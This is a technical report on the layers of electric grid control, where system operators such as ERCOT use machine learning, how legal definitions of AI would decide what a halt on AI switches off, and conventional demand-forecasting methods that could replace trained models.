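# Machine learning in electric grid operation and whether grids can run without it

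## How an electric grid is run and what counts as machine learning

An electric grid carries power from generating plants to customers over a shared network of lines, and a system operator keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment. The operator for most of Texas, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), manages about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). System operators increasingly use machine learning, meaning methods whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from hand-written rules. It helps them forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, decide how to run power stations and relieve overloaded lines, and find faults. The question is whether they could manage if an order switched off every such model at once and kept them all off for weeks, and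 how that would affect costs and reliability.

Enforcing an emergency stop to AI would require working electricity. Officials would need telephones, networks and lit offices, and everyone else would still need water, heating and hospitals. If switching off the models also caused blackouts, a government would hesitate to give the order, and each day without power would add to the pressure to withdraw it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, describes a related circular dependency, in which AI depends on the grid, grid planners turn to AI to cope with the demand AI creates, and those planners may come to understand less of the system.

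Utilities' dependence on AI is growing, though unevenly. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand, but that inconsistent and unauditable outputs hold back wider use. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools that would support operators in real time, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. New York's audit of how its utilities use AI, covered in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, cited a risk in "growing dependency".

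### Supply, demand and frequency

A grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so plants must produce power as fast as customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether the two rates match. Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, completing 60 full cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and this frequency follows the speed of the large generators. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees grid reliability in North America. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each connected region as a single large machine because all the conventional generators in a region turn in step.

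When customers draw more power than the plants put in, the difference comes from the energy in the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and frequency rises. NERC compares this to a town's water tanks, in which the pumps are the power plants, the taps are the customers, and the water level is the frequency. A falling level shows that the pumps are supplying too little, without anyone adding up what the taps use.

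According to *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), automatic switches across most of the United States start cutting off some customers when frequency drops from 60 hertz to 59.5, a fall of less than one per cent. In Texas, the threshold is 59.3 hertz. These cuts protect the remaining customers from a general collapse.

Any plant can measure frequency at its own terminals, so the fastest controls need no forecast, message from a control room or information about what went wrong. Machine learning is therefore of little use to them.

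### The layers of control

Several layers of control keep supply and demand in balance, each acting more slowly and covering more of the grid than the one below it. The timescales for inertia, governors and automatic generation control come from NERC.

| Layer | Timescale | Standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | No method: a physical effect |
| Governor response | 10–60 seconds | Fixed control law at each plant |
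| Automatic generation control | 1–10 minutes | Fixed control law, run centrally |
| Dispatch | Typically every 5 minutes | Optimisation solver, fed by a short-range forecast |
| Unit commitment | Usually a day ahead | Optimisation solver, fed by a day-ahead forecast |
| Maintenance and planning | Months to years | Schedules, physical simulations and long-range forecasts |

In an example from Denholm and colleagues, a 1,000-megawatt plant fails in a region where 29 identical plants are still running. Demand has not changed, so the remaining plants' rotors at first supply the missing power from their energy of motion, about 34 megawatts each. This effect, called inertia, lasts a few seconds and slows the fall in frequency without stopping it.

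Governors stop the fall in frequency. A governor opens a plant's fuel or steam valve when the shaft slows and closes it when the shaft speeds up. Early governors did this with a pair of spinning metal balls. Engineers fix the strength of the response with a setting called droop, so the response doesn't depend on training data. At the typical droop of 5 per cent, a frequency error of 5 per cent (3 hertz) would change output by the plant's full capacity, and smaller errors change it proportionally. A dip of 0.06 hertz is a fiftieth of 3 hertz, so a 500-megawatt plant adds 10 megawatts if it has spare capacity and the dip is large enough to trigger the governor.

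Wind, solar and battery plants need a separate check because software controls how they respond to frequency errors. They connect through power electronics, which supply no inertia of their own but, as Denholm and colleagues point out, can detect and correct a frequency error many times faster than a steam valve can. A plant owner preparing for an AI halt would want to confirm that this software follows a fixed rule.

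Governors leave the frequency steady but too low. Bringing it back to 60 hertz is the work of automatic generation control, a program in the control room that adjusts the output of selected plants. It normally starts sending signals about 30 seconds after a plant fails, according to ERCOT's *An Introduction to BES Frequency Management after a Generator Trips Off-line* (2014); until then the recovery needs no central instruction at all. Where several operators share one region, each program works from a number called the area control error:

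$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}$$

$NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net flows of power out of the operator's area, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and $I_{ME}$ is a small correction for metering errors. $B$, the frequency bias, is the power the area is expected to contribute to support the interconnected grid when frequency departs from schedule, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. It is negative by convention.

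In NERC's worked example, an area with a bias of −50 has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first bracket gives −10. The frequency term gives +5, because frequency is slightly high and the area should be helping to lower it. The result is −5, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more. The program repeats this calculation at least every six seconds. An engineer could check the standard version by hand, though Stewart and colleagues note that researchers have tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, for the same job.

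Dispatch sets the output of plants that are already running. Unit commitment decides ahead of time which plants to start, because a large steam plant can take many hours to warm up. Both traditionally rely on what Stewart and colleagues call "mathematical programming and expert rules". An engineer writes down each plant's costs and limits, the limits of the power lines, and the requirement that supply equal demand. A solver then searches for the cheapest plan that meets these constraints. The solver does not learn from past answers, and the same inputs and settings should produce the same plan or one that costs about as much.

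The main weakness of a solver's plan is its inputs. If the forecast for the evening peak is 40,000 megawatts and demand reaches 42,000, the plan will be 2,000 megawatts short, however well the solver worked. In daily operation, machine learning is used mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine.

Operators cover part of the risk with reserve. They size some of it based on the largest single source of power that an area could expect to lose, according to ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025). This rule requires a list of plants and connections but no learned model. The size of the reserve they hold against forecast errors, however, depends on how good the forecasts are.

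Maintenance and planning are the slowest layer of grid operation. Operators schedule when plants and lines may go out of service, and planners simulate what new plants, lines and large customers would do to the network. Machine learning is reaching this layer too. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for the studies that precede a new connection. Losing such a tool would lengthen the queue for new connections but would not cause immediate blackouts.

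An AI halt would therefore affect the slow layers first and the faster ones later. Inertia, governors and automatic generation control would work as usual in the first minute. Over the following hours and days, poorer forecasts would lead operators to start too few plants or the wrong ones, dispatch would have larger gaps to close, and reserves would run down more often. People would have time to react, but the fast layers offer no protection against a long run of bad forecasts. A governor can raise a plant's output only if the plant has spare capacity, and a day-ahead plan that was badly short may have used up that capacity before any equipment fails.

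### The control room and the loss of any one element

Operators see the grid through the energy management system, the control-room software that collects measurements, works out the state of the network and sends instructions. Most such systems poll their meters every two to six seconds, by NERC's account. The readings arrive slightly out of step with one another, and some are wrong. A program called the state estimator reconciles them. It looks for the set of voltages $x$ across the network that best explains all the readings together:

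$$\min_x \sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the reading from meter $i$, $h_i(x)$ is the reading expected from circuit laws if the voltages were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's typical error, so more accurate meters get more weight. This method is called weighted least squares, and control rooms have relied on it for decades.

The estimate feeds contingency analysis. Engineers follow the N-1 rule, which means a grid must be able to lose any one element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator, and stay within its limits. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 500 megawatts and each is carrying 300, the failure of one would force the other to take 600 and overload it. The operator therefore has to hold the pair to 500 in total even when both are working. Real lines can often exceed their normal limit for a few minutes, which relaxes the figure somewhat.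 On a real network, software repeats this test every few minutes for hundreds or thousands of possible failures, each time solving the power flow equations with one element missing. When a failure would cause an overload, operators change the output of plants in advance.

None of this needs machine learning, though it does need a lot of computing. ERCOT calls its optimisation of power flows under these security limits computationally intensive, so it limits the scope of its real-time studies and lists machine learning as a possible way to speed them up. Researchers have already built neural networks that imitate the solver's answers and run much faster, as Stewart and colleagues describe. If machine learning were halted, an operator using one of these networks would have to return to the slower solver, and could not do the optimisation at all if it had retired the solver.

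Protective relays work at the equipment itself and open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second of a fault, without a command from the control room.

### Where machine learning begins

An order to stop AI has to identify what it stops, and the available definitions disagree about ordinary grid software.

The simplest demand forecast is a linear regression. An engineer might assume that demand on summer afternoons equals a constant plus a fixed number of megawatts for each degree of temperature, and a computer finds the two numbers that best match past records. An ERCOT document lists linear regression as a machine-learning technique, with demand forecasting as the example, but its introduction contrasts machine learning with "traditional approaches" that rely on linear models. Engineers commonly use the term both ways, and the difference rarely matters unless someone proposes to ban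 machine learning.

US law defines artificial intelligence more broadly still. Section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, in the chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems take in information about an environment, automatically turn it into a model and use the model to formulate options. Stewart and colleagues quote this definition but concede that no exact and well-accepted one exists.

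A dispatch solver closely fits the definition in 9401(3). People set the objective, which is lowest cost. Meters supply the view of the environment, software turns the readings into a model of the network, and the output is an instruction to a power plant. The text does not require a trained model, though a lawyer could argue that the statute's phrase "model inference" implies one. The definition of machine learning, at 9401(11), does require one because it applies to systems that "automatically learn and improve on the basis of data or experience", and a solver does neither. A halt order that used the definition in paragraph 3 could therefore shut down dispatch itself, while one that used paragraph 11 would leave it running.

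The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, draw the line elsewhere. They exclude linear and logistic regression from the definition of an AI system, along with forecasts that merely repeat an average, but include a model that learns to predict energy consumption from smart meter and weather data. These classifications match an engineer's intuition, but the guidelines also exclude learned models that speed up an established optimisation method or a physical simulation, such as a weather model with a trained component for clouds. A neural network that replaces a power-flow solver might be excluded for the same reason, although it is plainly a trained model. Elsewhere, the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

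The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected to a similar tension. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* contrasts the Commission's exclusion of optimisation aids with its description of an AI system's objective as optimising a cost function. The Commission rules out an exhaustive list and wants each system judged on its own features. That may suit a regulator with months to decide, but it would work badly for a control room on the night an order took effect.

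### Three scopes of a halt

What a grid would lose depends on which of three orders its operator received.

The narrowest would stop only generative models, such as chatbots, and models that run in commercial cloud data centres. This would barely affect many control rooms. ERCOT says cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure limit its use of cloud services, so its operational tools tend to run on its own machines. Any effect would come through outside suppliers, whose forecasts may well run in a cloud.

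A wider order would stop all trained models wherever they run. These include tree ensembles (large collections of automatically built decision rules) and neural networks on an operator's own servers, such as those ERCOT uses to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads. The order would still allow solvers, control laws, physical simulations and simple formulas.

The widest order would stop everything fitted to data, including regression. This would avoid arguments about how complicated a model must be before it counts as AI, but it would rule out some of the fallbacks, such as a regression on temperature, which is an obvious replacement for a neural network that forecasts demand. Read literally, the order would also forbid the state estimator, which fits voltages to meter readings every time it runs, and the bias setting in automatic generation control, which engineers approximate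 from how their area has responded to past disturbances. An operator who complied in full would lose a reliable picture of the network along with the forecasts, and it is hard to see how switching off a least-squares fit would make anyone safer.

From here on, an AI halt means a halt of all trained models unless the text states a different scope. A regression counts as a conventional method if it is short enough for an engineer to read every coefficient, judge whether it makes sense and change it by hand. A formula with a dozen terms qualifies, but an ensemble with thousands of branching rules does not, and in practice neither does a regression with several hundred automatically selected terms. Some cases in between are doubtful, which is a reason for operators and regulators to agree in advance on a list of permitted programs by name.

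## Finding out where grid operators use machine learning

An operator cannot draw up a list of permitted programs until it knows which of its programs contain trained models. Many operators would find that hard to establish. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) analyses a survey of about 110 people who use or develop machine learning for power grids. Half described scattered interest across several departments, with isolated prototypes and no common plan. In such an organisation, the control room could end up checking an engineer's experimental forecast every day without anyone having entered it in a software register.

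### Making an inventory

It is safer to start from the functions that grid operators perform than to search a software register for "AI", which would miss forecasts from outside companies and models inside larger products. Someone traces each number that an operator or a solver relies on, such as tomorrow's peak demand, to the program that produced it, and then to the programs that supplied that program's inputs. A demand forecast might come from a regression that any engineer can read, but the regression might use temperatures from a weather service that runs a neural network. If AI were halted, the regression would still be usable, but it would need another source of temperatures.

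Each entry should give the type of model, who runs it, where it runs, what happens to its output, and whether a conventional method still runs beside it. The type of model determines how broad a halt would have to be to stop it. The organisation that runs the model would have to carry out the order, since a grid operator can switch off its own server but not a forecasting company's. Location matters because a halt that governments enforced through commercial data centres would miss a model on a computer in the control room's basement.

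It is useful to record whether a person sees a model's output before it takes effect and has time to reject it. This distinguishes advisory use, where a model recommends something and a person decides, from closed-loop use, where the output acts on equipment without a person approving it. The two are easy to confuse. A short-range demand forecast displayed on a screen can look advisory, but if software passes it straight to the dispatch solver, in practice nobody approves it.

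Under fallback, the inventory should give the date the conventional method last produced a result that somebody used, because a plain "yes" doesn't show whether the method is ready. The "yes" might refer to a regression that runs every hour on live data, with someone comparing its errors to the neural network's, and that could take over at once, or to one stored on a disk with coefficients from 2019 and an input feed that no longer exists.

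An Idaho National Laboratory white paper by Stewart and colleagues describes four ways a utility acquires AI. It can build a model, buy one, receive one embedded in a larger product, or install an edge device, which is field equipment that runs a model locally. An in-house model usually has an owner who can answer questions about it, and a purchased model has a contract. Embedded models are harder to find because a vendor can add one in a routine software update, without the utility deciding to buy AI. Edge devices may be listed in the equipment register only as cameras or sensors. The utility has to ask manufacturers about embedded models and edge devices, and could require them to disclose this information in future contracts.

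### How many operators use it

Surveys give a rough idea of what an inventory would show. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, surveyed grid operators in 13 countries for *Energy and AI*, including Australia, China, France, the Netherlands and the United States. It reported that in 2024, 23 per cent of operators used AI in real-time operations, 54 per cent used it to plan grid development, and nearly 70 per cent used it to maintain equipment and plan how to run it.

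In real time, operators used AI mainly to forecast demand and generation and to calculate imbalances between them. Some operators avoided it or allowed it only as an assistant that advises staff. According to the IEA, some operators have such assistants, but real-time operations still rely on conventional tools and human expertise. This is reassuring for anyone planning a halt, because a method in daily use is a much better fallback than a retired one.

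The sample was probably very small. The IEA also reports that around 30 per cent of respondents used image recognition and 8 per cent used generative AI to diagnose faults. All five percentages match whole numbers out of 13: three, seven, nine, four and one. This suggests one operator per country, though a multiple of 13 would also fit. If there were 13 respondents, the 23 per cent would be three operators and the 8 per cent would be one.

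Cremer and colleagues' survey was larger but less focused on operators. System operators and utilities made up 52 per cent of the respondents, vendors 22 per cent and academics 26 per cent. For forecasts of demand and small-scale generation, 48 per cent chose "already in use". No other category came close:

| Use | Already in use |
|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and small-scale generation | 48% |
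| Risk assessment | 9% |
| Grid monitoring | 8% |
| Simulation | 7% |
| Market management | 7% |
| Operations processes | 6% |
| Reporting assistance | 6% |
| Unplanned emergencies | 5% |

These figures are shares of respondents, not of control rooms, and a vendor that sells a forecasting product could reasonably tick "already in use". But forecasting leads every other function by so much that the mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the gap. Operators are most likely to use a trained model for forecasting.

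CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a technical brochure from an international association of power engineers, reports a survey of 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, conducted between late 2022 and early 2023. This appears to be the same survey that Cremer and colleagues report, since the numbers nearly match and they thank the CIGRE working group, to which several of them belonged. The two reports should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The survey largely predates control-room tools built on language models, because ChatGPT came out at about the time people were answering.

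The two surveys' figures for forecasting are hard to compare. The IEA counted some forecasting as real-time operation, and only 23 per cent of its respondents used AI for anything in that category. But an operator that uses a neural network only for tomorrow's demand might well have reported it under operation planning. A better survey would list each forecast by name and time horizon.

The surveys probably also count some software that contains no trained model. As an example of AI in planning, the IEA mentions that Elia, the Belgian operator, calculates power flows on graphics processors. These chips often run neural networks, but they can also solve ordinary circuit equations, and Elia may use them only for that. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, lists "optimisation code for automated energy trading" among the uses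 of AI. Anyone compiling an inventory would have to check whether each such program contains a trained model.

Broader surveys are less informative about control rooms. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes an IEA survey which found that poor digital skills, fragmented data, cybersecurity worries and weak policy support were holding back adoption, but it covered energy companies in general, which may use AI mostly in offices, mines or customer service. ERCOT, citing a September 2024 NERC white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, describes adoption among North American grid organisations as ranging from minimal to full integration. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, is cautious about its own trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*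 (2024) concludes that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and sets out five needs that an operator must meet first.

### Texas

ERCOT's August 2025 review of machine learning is close to a public inventory. Two of the tools it lists as in current use contain trained models. One forecasts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their use quickly.

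Both tools forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Seven trained models, most built from decision trees, each produce a forecast, and the tool averages them. A neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. All eight models learn from ERCOT's records of recent operation.

The tools retrain at the start of every day on the previous ten days of data. They don't need a long unbroken history, so they should be easy to restart after a halt. But daily retraining would complicate any exemption for models that a regulator had already examined, because the model changes slightly each day.

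ERCOT's staff read the forecasts on an internal website that they use to analyse problems in the market, so this use is advisory. The review does not mention a fallback. The simplest would be a persistence forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the latest one, perhaps with an adjustment for the time of day.

In a typical week, the battery forecast was wrong by 6.2 per cent on average, or about 619 megawatt-hours, and the flexible-load forecast by 6.6 per cent, or about 185 megawatts. Between 4 and 7 in the evening, the flexible-load error rose to 16 per cent, or about 449 megawatts. Power is often expensive in those hours, which gives customers with flexible loads a reason to switch off, so the trained models are least accurate when operators most want the forecast. If a cruder method doubled the evening error, the forecast would be off by about 900 megawatts, roughly the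 output of one large power plant, on a grid with 142,600 megawatts of installed capacity. Operators would notice the error, but they already plan for the loss of a plant that size.

A third tool looks for electricity prices that are wrong because bad data went into the dispatch program. It is still in development, although one sentence of the review describes machine learning for market anomalies as already deployed. ERCOT currently finds these errors with a rule-based model, which is slow and prone to error, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool uses trained models and two standard statistical tests that flag values unusually far from the average. In a halt, ERCOT could keep the tests and return to the rule-based model. Some market errors would take longer to find, which would cost somebody money but would not by itself put the power supply at risk.

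The review's list of current machine-learning tools does not include ERCOT's main forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, some of which ERCOT buys from vendors. These forecasts may still use machine learning, since the CIGRE survey suggests that trained models are most common in forecasting. To find out, ERCOT would need to ask each vendor what kind of model produces the forecasts, whether the weather data behind them also comes from a trained model, and what the vendor could deliver without trained models.

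The review also lists 14 potential uses, with preliminary ratings of their benefits. The uses include predicting which plants will break down, locating the source of power oscillations and speeding up the optimisation of power flows. They don't belong in an inventory of current dependence, but each is worth rechecking every year.

One item on the list has a design that would make a halt easier. ERCOT already predicts the grid's inertia with a conventional model, and it suggests that machine learning could correct that model's results. The conventional model would have to keep running, so ERCOT would still have a usable, if slightly worse, prediction after switching off the correction. If a neural network replaced the conventional model instead, switching it off would leave ERCOT with no prediction. An inventory should therefore record whether each machine learning system corrects a conventional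 model or replaces it.

### Where the models run

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which set security requirements for the computers that run the high-voltage grid, limit ERCOT's use of cloud services. ERCOT says the standards' definitions may need revising before they can properly accommodate protected equipment in a cloud. The alternative is to buy powerful computers and keep them on site, which raises problems of cost and access.

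An operator can switch off on-site models itself and check that they are off. But if a government tried to enforce a halt by closing large data centres, those models would keep running, and the government would have to rely on the operator's report that it had switched them off. The government could, however, stop vendors' cloud-based models without warning the control room. If an inventory omits where each model is hosted, its readers can't tell which forecasts might disappear first.

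ERCOT lists its staff's limited experience with machine learning as another barrier to adoption. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of them are ready to build trained models. This is an advantage for now if machine learning is halted, because the staff understand the physical and economic methods that would replace it.

### Compulsory reporting in New York

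Voluntary surveys cover only the utilities that choose to answer, but New York has begun to require answers. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), New York utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. Their first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November, and they must then report twice a year. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide the required inventory.

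Twice-yearly reports would show whether dependence is growing, which a single survey cannot do. The split between classical and generative models is also useful, because the narrowest kind of halt would stop generative models but not an on-site forecasting model. The commission, though, said it was worried about other things, including privacy, AI models that make things up, and a new kind of threat to critical infrastructure. A regulator preparing for a halt would also want to know where each model runs, whether it acts without approval, and when its fallback last worked. Adding those questions to a form that utilities already have to fill in would take little extra work.

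Many of the answers will have little to do with keeping the grid in balance. King (2026) notes in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* that utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. If a chatbot that answers billing questions went offline, customers would wait longer on the telephone. An outage model matters more because it helps a utility decide where to send repair crews after a storm. Neither decides which power plants run. A separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, does that, so a complete set of utility filings could still leave out the state's main control room.

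### Operators in other countries

State Grid, China's largest grid company, appears to have gone furthest in combining functions. According to the IEA, it has applied reinforcement learning to scheduling and to choosing how to operate its equipment. Eco-Business' *AI to act as 'fusion layer'* describes a city-scale platform, also built by State Grid, that joins forecasting, trading, regulation and settlement. Combining functions may help operators respond faster, but it makes it harder to list where they use machine learning. If one program forecasts demand and trades on the result, engineers need to know whether they can switch off the forecast and enter a number by hand.

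In France, Belgium and Japan, the clearest examples involve equipment maintenance. RTE, Elia and TEPCO told the IEA that they had used AI to analyse images of their assets, particularly to spot trees growing too close to power lines. People can do this work from photographs or on foot, but more slowly. RTE has also supported a series of research competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which researchers train models to make operating decisions on a simulated grid. These competitions do not show that trained models make such decisions for the real French grid.

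Ireland's EirGrid and South Korea's KEPCO use AI in planning, and Chile's system operator uses it to simulate a wider range of future grids.

The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* advises system operators to consider how to integrate AI tools with existing tools, algorithms and processes. The way they are integrated could make it easier or harder to halt the use of machine learning. An operator can easily remove a trained model that runs beside an existing program, but not one that supplies a number the program needs to run.

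Britain and India were not among the IEA's 13 countries, so its percentages are not direct evidence about them. Even in the sampled countries, one operator's answer may be weak evidence about the others, particularly in the United States, where several large organisations run different parts of the grid.

### Language models and agents

Most language-model tools for control rooms are prototypes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation with utilities as members, presented several of its own in March 2026, in the first webcast of its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026). One helps operators sort through alarms, because a single fault can trigger many at once and an operator has to work out which matter. The operator types a question in plain English and receives a table of results, a diagram and a written explanation.

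EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says this design eliminates hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. The separation should keep made-up alarms out of the table, but it may not stop the model from misinterpreting a question or explaining a correct table badly. A recent version also suggests basic actions, so the tool is more involved in the operator's decisions, though a person still has to carry out the actions.

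The tool can run on a laptop or a local server without an internet connection, or in a private cloud that sends requests to a commercial model. Two utilities could therefore use the same product and lose it under different orders. Halting generative AI would stop both versions, but closing commercial data centres would stop only the cloud version. Without the tool, operators would go back to reading the alarm list directly, which they would need to have practised.

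A second EPRI tool, Raphson, helps engineers study the grid. The engineer describes a task, the software proposes a plan for approval, and a group of AI agents then runs simulations and writes up the results. EPRI is also experimenting with agents that study protective relays, and the design includes checking that relays work together and updating their settings. A third prototype writes scripts for simulating very fast electrical disturbances.

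Switching off one of these tools does not undo what it has already produced. A relay setting that an agent proposed last year would stay in the relay, and a script that a language model wrote would still run. This is mostly good, because equipment would not suddenly lose its settings, but engineers who later found a mistake would have to correct it without the tool that made it. An ordinary inventory would miss these outputs, so this one should record which settings and programs came from a model and whether an engineer checked them.

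Another project is eGridGPT, a language model for electric grids from NREL, a US government energy laboratory. ENTSO-E's list of uses includes language models that search technical documents and assist with system operation. Funding from the Genesis Mission will probably bring more prototypes into control rooms. Utilities are also turning to large technology companies for more established functions. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting. In a halt, losing that forecasting may matter more than losing any chatbot, because plant schedules depend on forecasts.

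### Status and fallbacks by function

The survey figures above cover AI use but don't measure how many organisations could manage without it. The last column of this table is therefore a judgement based on how each function works, and an operator would have to check it against its own systems. "In parallel" means that the conventional method normally keeps running while the trained model is in use.

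| Function | Typical status of machine learning | Conventional fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and solar output | Common; may feed solvers without a person's approval | Simpler formulas and physical weather models; in parallel at some operators, possibly retired at others |
| Forecasting battery charge and large flexible loads | In advisory use at ERCOT | Latest readings, adjusted for time of day; easy to set up |
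| Unit commitment and dispatch | Mostly research; State Grid reports using it for scheduling | Optimisation solver; usually still the main method |
| Optimising power flows around overloaded lines | A potential use at ERCOT | Existing solver; slower but in service |
| Assessing the risk of failures | Uncommon: 9% in Cremer and colleagues' survey | Contingency analysis; in parallel |
| Sorting alarms | Language-model prototypes, advisory | Alarm lists and written procedures; in parallel, if staff still practise |
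| Detecting market price errors | In development at ERCOT | Rule-based checks; in service |
| Automatic generation control | Research | Fixed control law; in service |
| Voltage control on local networks | A potential closed-loop use, according to the IEA | Regulators with fixed settings; check that they remain installed |
| Inspecting and maintaining equipment | Common, mostly advisory | Inspections by people and fixed schedules; limited by staff numbers |
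| Planning the grid | Used by about half of the IEA's respondents | Physical simulations; slower but usually still available |

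## Forecasting electricity demand without machine learning

Operators use trained models most often for forecasting, so demand forecasts are among the first things they would have to produce another way if machine learning were halted. Load forecasting is much older than these models. Engineers began doing it in the 1940s, according to *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026).

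### What the forecasts are for

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) sorts forecasts into horizons of 15 to 60 minutes, up to six hours, and a day ahead. Operators use forecasts for the next hour in dispatch. Over that time, demand usually changes by about as much as it did at the same time a week earlier, so an operator can forecast it by adding last week's change to the latest reading. If demand is 41,000 megawatts at 17:00 on a Tuesday, and it rose by 600 megawatts in the following half hour last Tuesday, the forecast for 17:30 is 41,600 megawatts.

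Forecasts for the next six hours help operators decide whether to start plants that can start quickly, such as gas turbines. The day-ahead forecast matters more, because operators use it to decide which slow-starting plants will run. They use longer forecasts to plan maintenance, fuel and the use of water in reservoirs. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian hydropower utility, forecasts hourly demand 10 to 12 days ahead using meteorologists' forecasts, and up to 42 days ahead using normal weather for the season, as Thomas reports in *Redefining load forecasting and management*.

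### The conventional methods

The simplest day-ahead method is to copy a similar day. To forecast a cold Wednesday in January, an engineer finds a recent working day with about the same temperatures, copies its 24 hourly values and scales them if demand has changed since. Hertel and colleagues use a cruder version, which copies the most recent day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday/holiday).

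Another version copies last week's values for Saturday, Sunday and Monday and yesterday's values for the other days, because demand on a Monday can differ greatly from demand the day before. In *How Seasonal Reference Choice Changes the Apparent Gains of Chronos Models*, ChandraMohan (2026) compared several such rules, using six weeks of earlier data to choose the best one for each place. In one zone of Tetouan, a Moroccan city, the chosen rule's error was a third lower than that of copying last week's values, but in another zone it was slightly higher. An operator should therefore test the rules on its own demand data before it needs them.

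Regression replaces the search for a similar day with a formula. This one is simplified from a model that Nikseresht (2026) sets out in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*:

$$\hat{L}_t = a_w + \beta^H_h F^H_t + \beta^C_h F^C_t$$

$\hat{L}_t$ is the forecast for hour $t$, and $a_w$ is the usual demand in that hour of the week when nobody needs heating or cooling. $F^H_t$ is how many degrees the temperature is below 15.5°C, and $F^C_t$ is how many degrees it is above 18.5°C; each is zero otherwise. The two $\beta$ coefficients are the extra megawatts per degree at that hour of the day. If $a_w$ is 38,000 megawatts for Tuesdays at 18:00, $\beta^H_h$ is 400 and the temperature is 5.5°C, the forecast is 38,000 + 400 × 10, or 42,000 megawatts. A full version adds terms for holidays, seasons and long-term growth. The 216 coefficients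 in the formula above form one weekly curve and two daily curves, which an engineer can plot and correct.

Buildings take time to cool down, so yesterday's cold still affects today's heating. Exponential smoothing handles this by replacing each hour's temperature shortfall $u_t$ with a running average:

$$F_t = \lambda u_t + (1-\lambda)F_{t-1}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the latest hour makes up a tenth of the average and the earlier hours together make up the rest. The delay is worth including. When Nikseresht removed it from a more elaborate model, the error rose by 37 per cent in New England and 29 per cent in PJM's area.

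Exponential smoothing can also forecast demand directly. An engineer keeps a running average for each hour of the week and moves it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards each new reading. If the average for Tuesdays at 18:00 is 40,000 megawatts, this week's reading is 42,000 and $\lambda$ is 0.3, the forecast for next Tuesday is 40,600. A higher $\lambda$ makes the forecast adjust faster to lasting changes in demand, but also makes it more sensitive to unusual days.

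Finally, operators check the forecast for the last few hours against actual demand, and adjust for events the formula leaves out, such as strikes, school holidays or storms. Thomas describes a large correction at Hydro-Québec during a heatwave on 22 May 2024. The older of the utility's two conventional models forecast the usual fall in demand, but demand did not fall, and an operator had to correct the forecast by 1,500 megawatts. The utility's neural network forecast demand correctly.

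### What trained models add

A tree ensemble can find combinations that nobody wrote into the formula, such as the extra air conditioning on a humid weekday afternoon. A neural network can learn more general patterns from long records of past demand and weather. Time-series foundation models are large neural networks trained on data from many fields, so users can forecast a new series without training a model. In the *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which covers 54 energy data sets, foundation models that received weather data had the lowest errors overall, and Amazon's Chronos-2 was the best of them.

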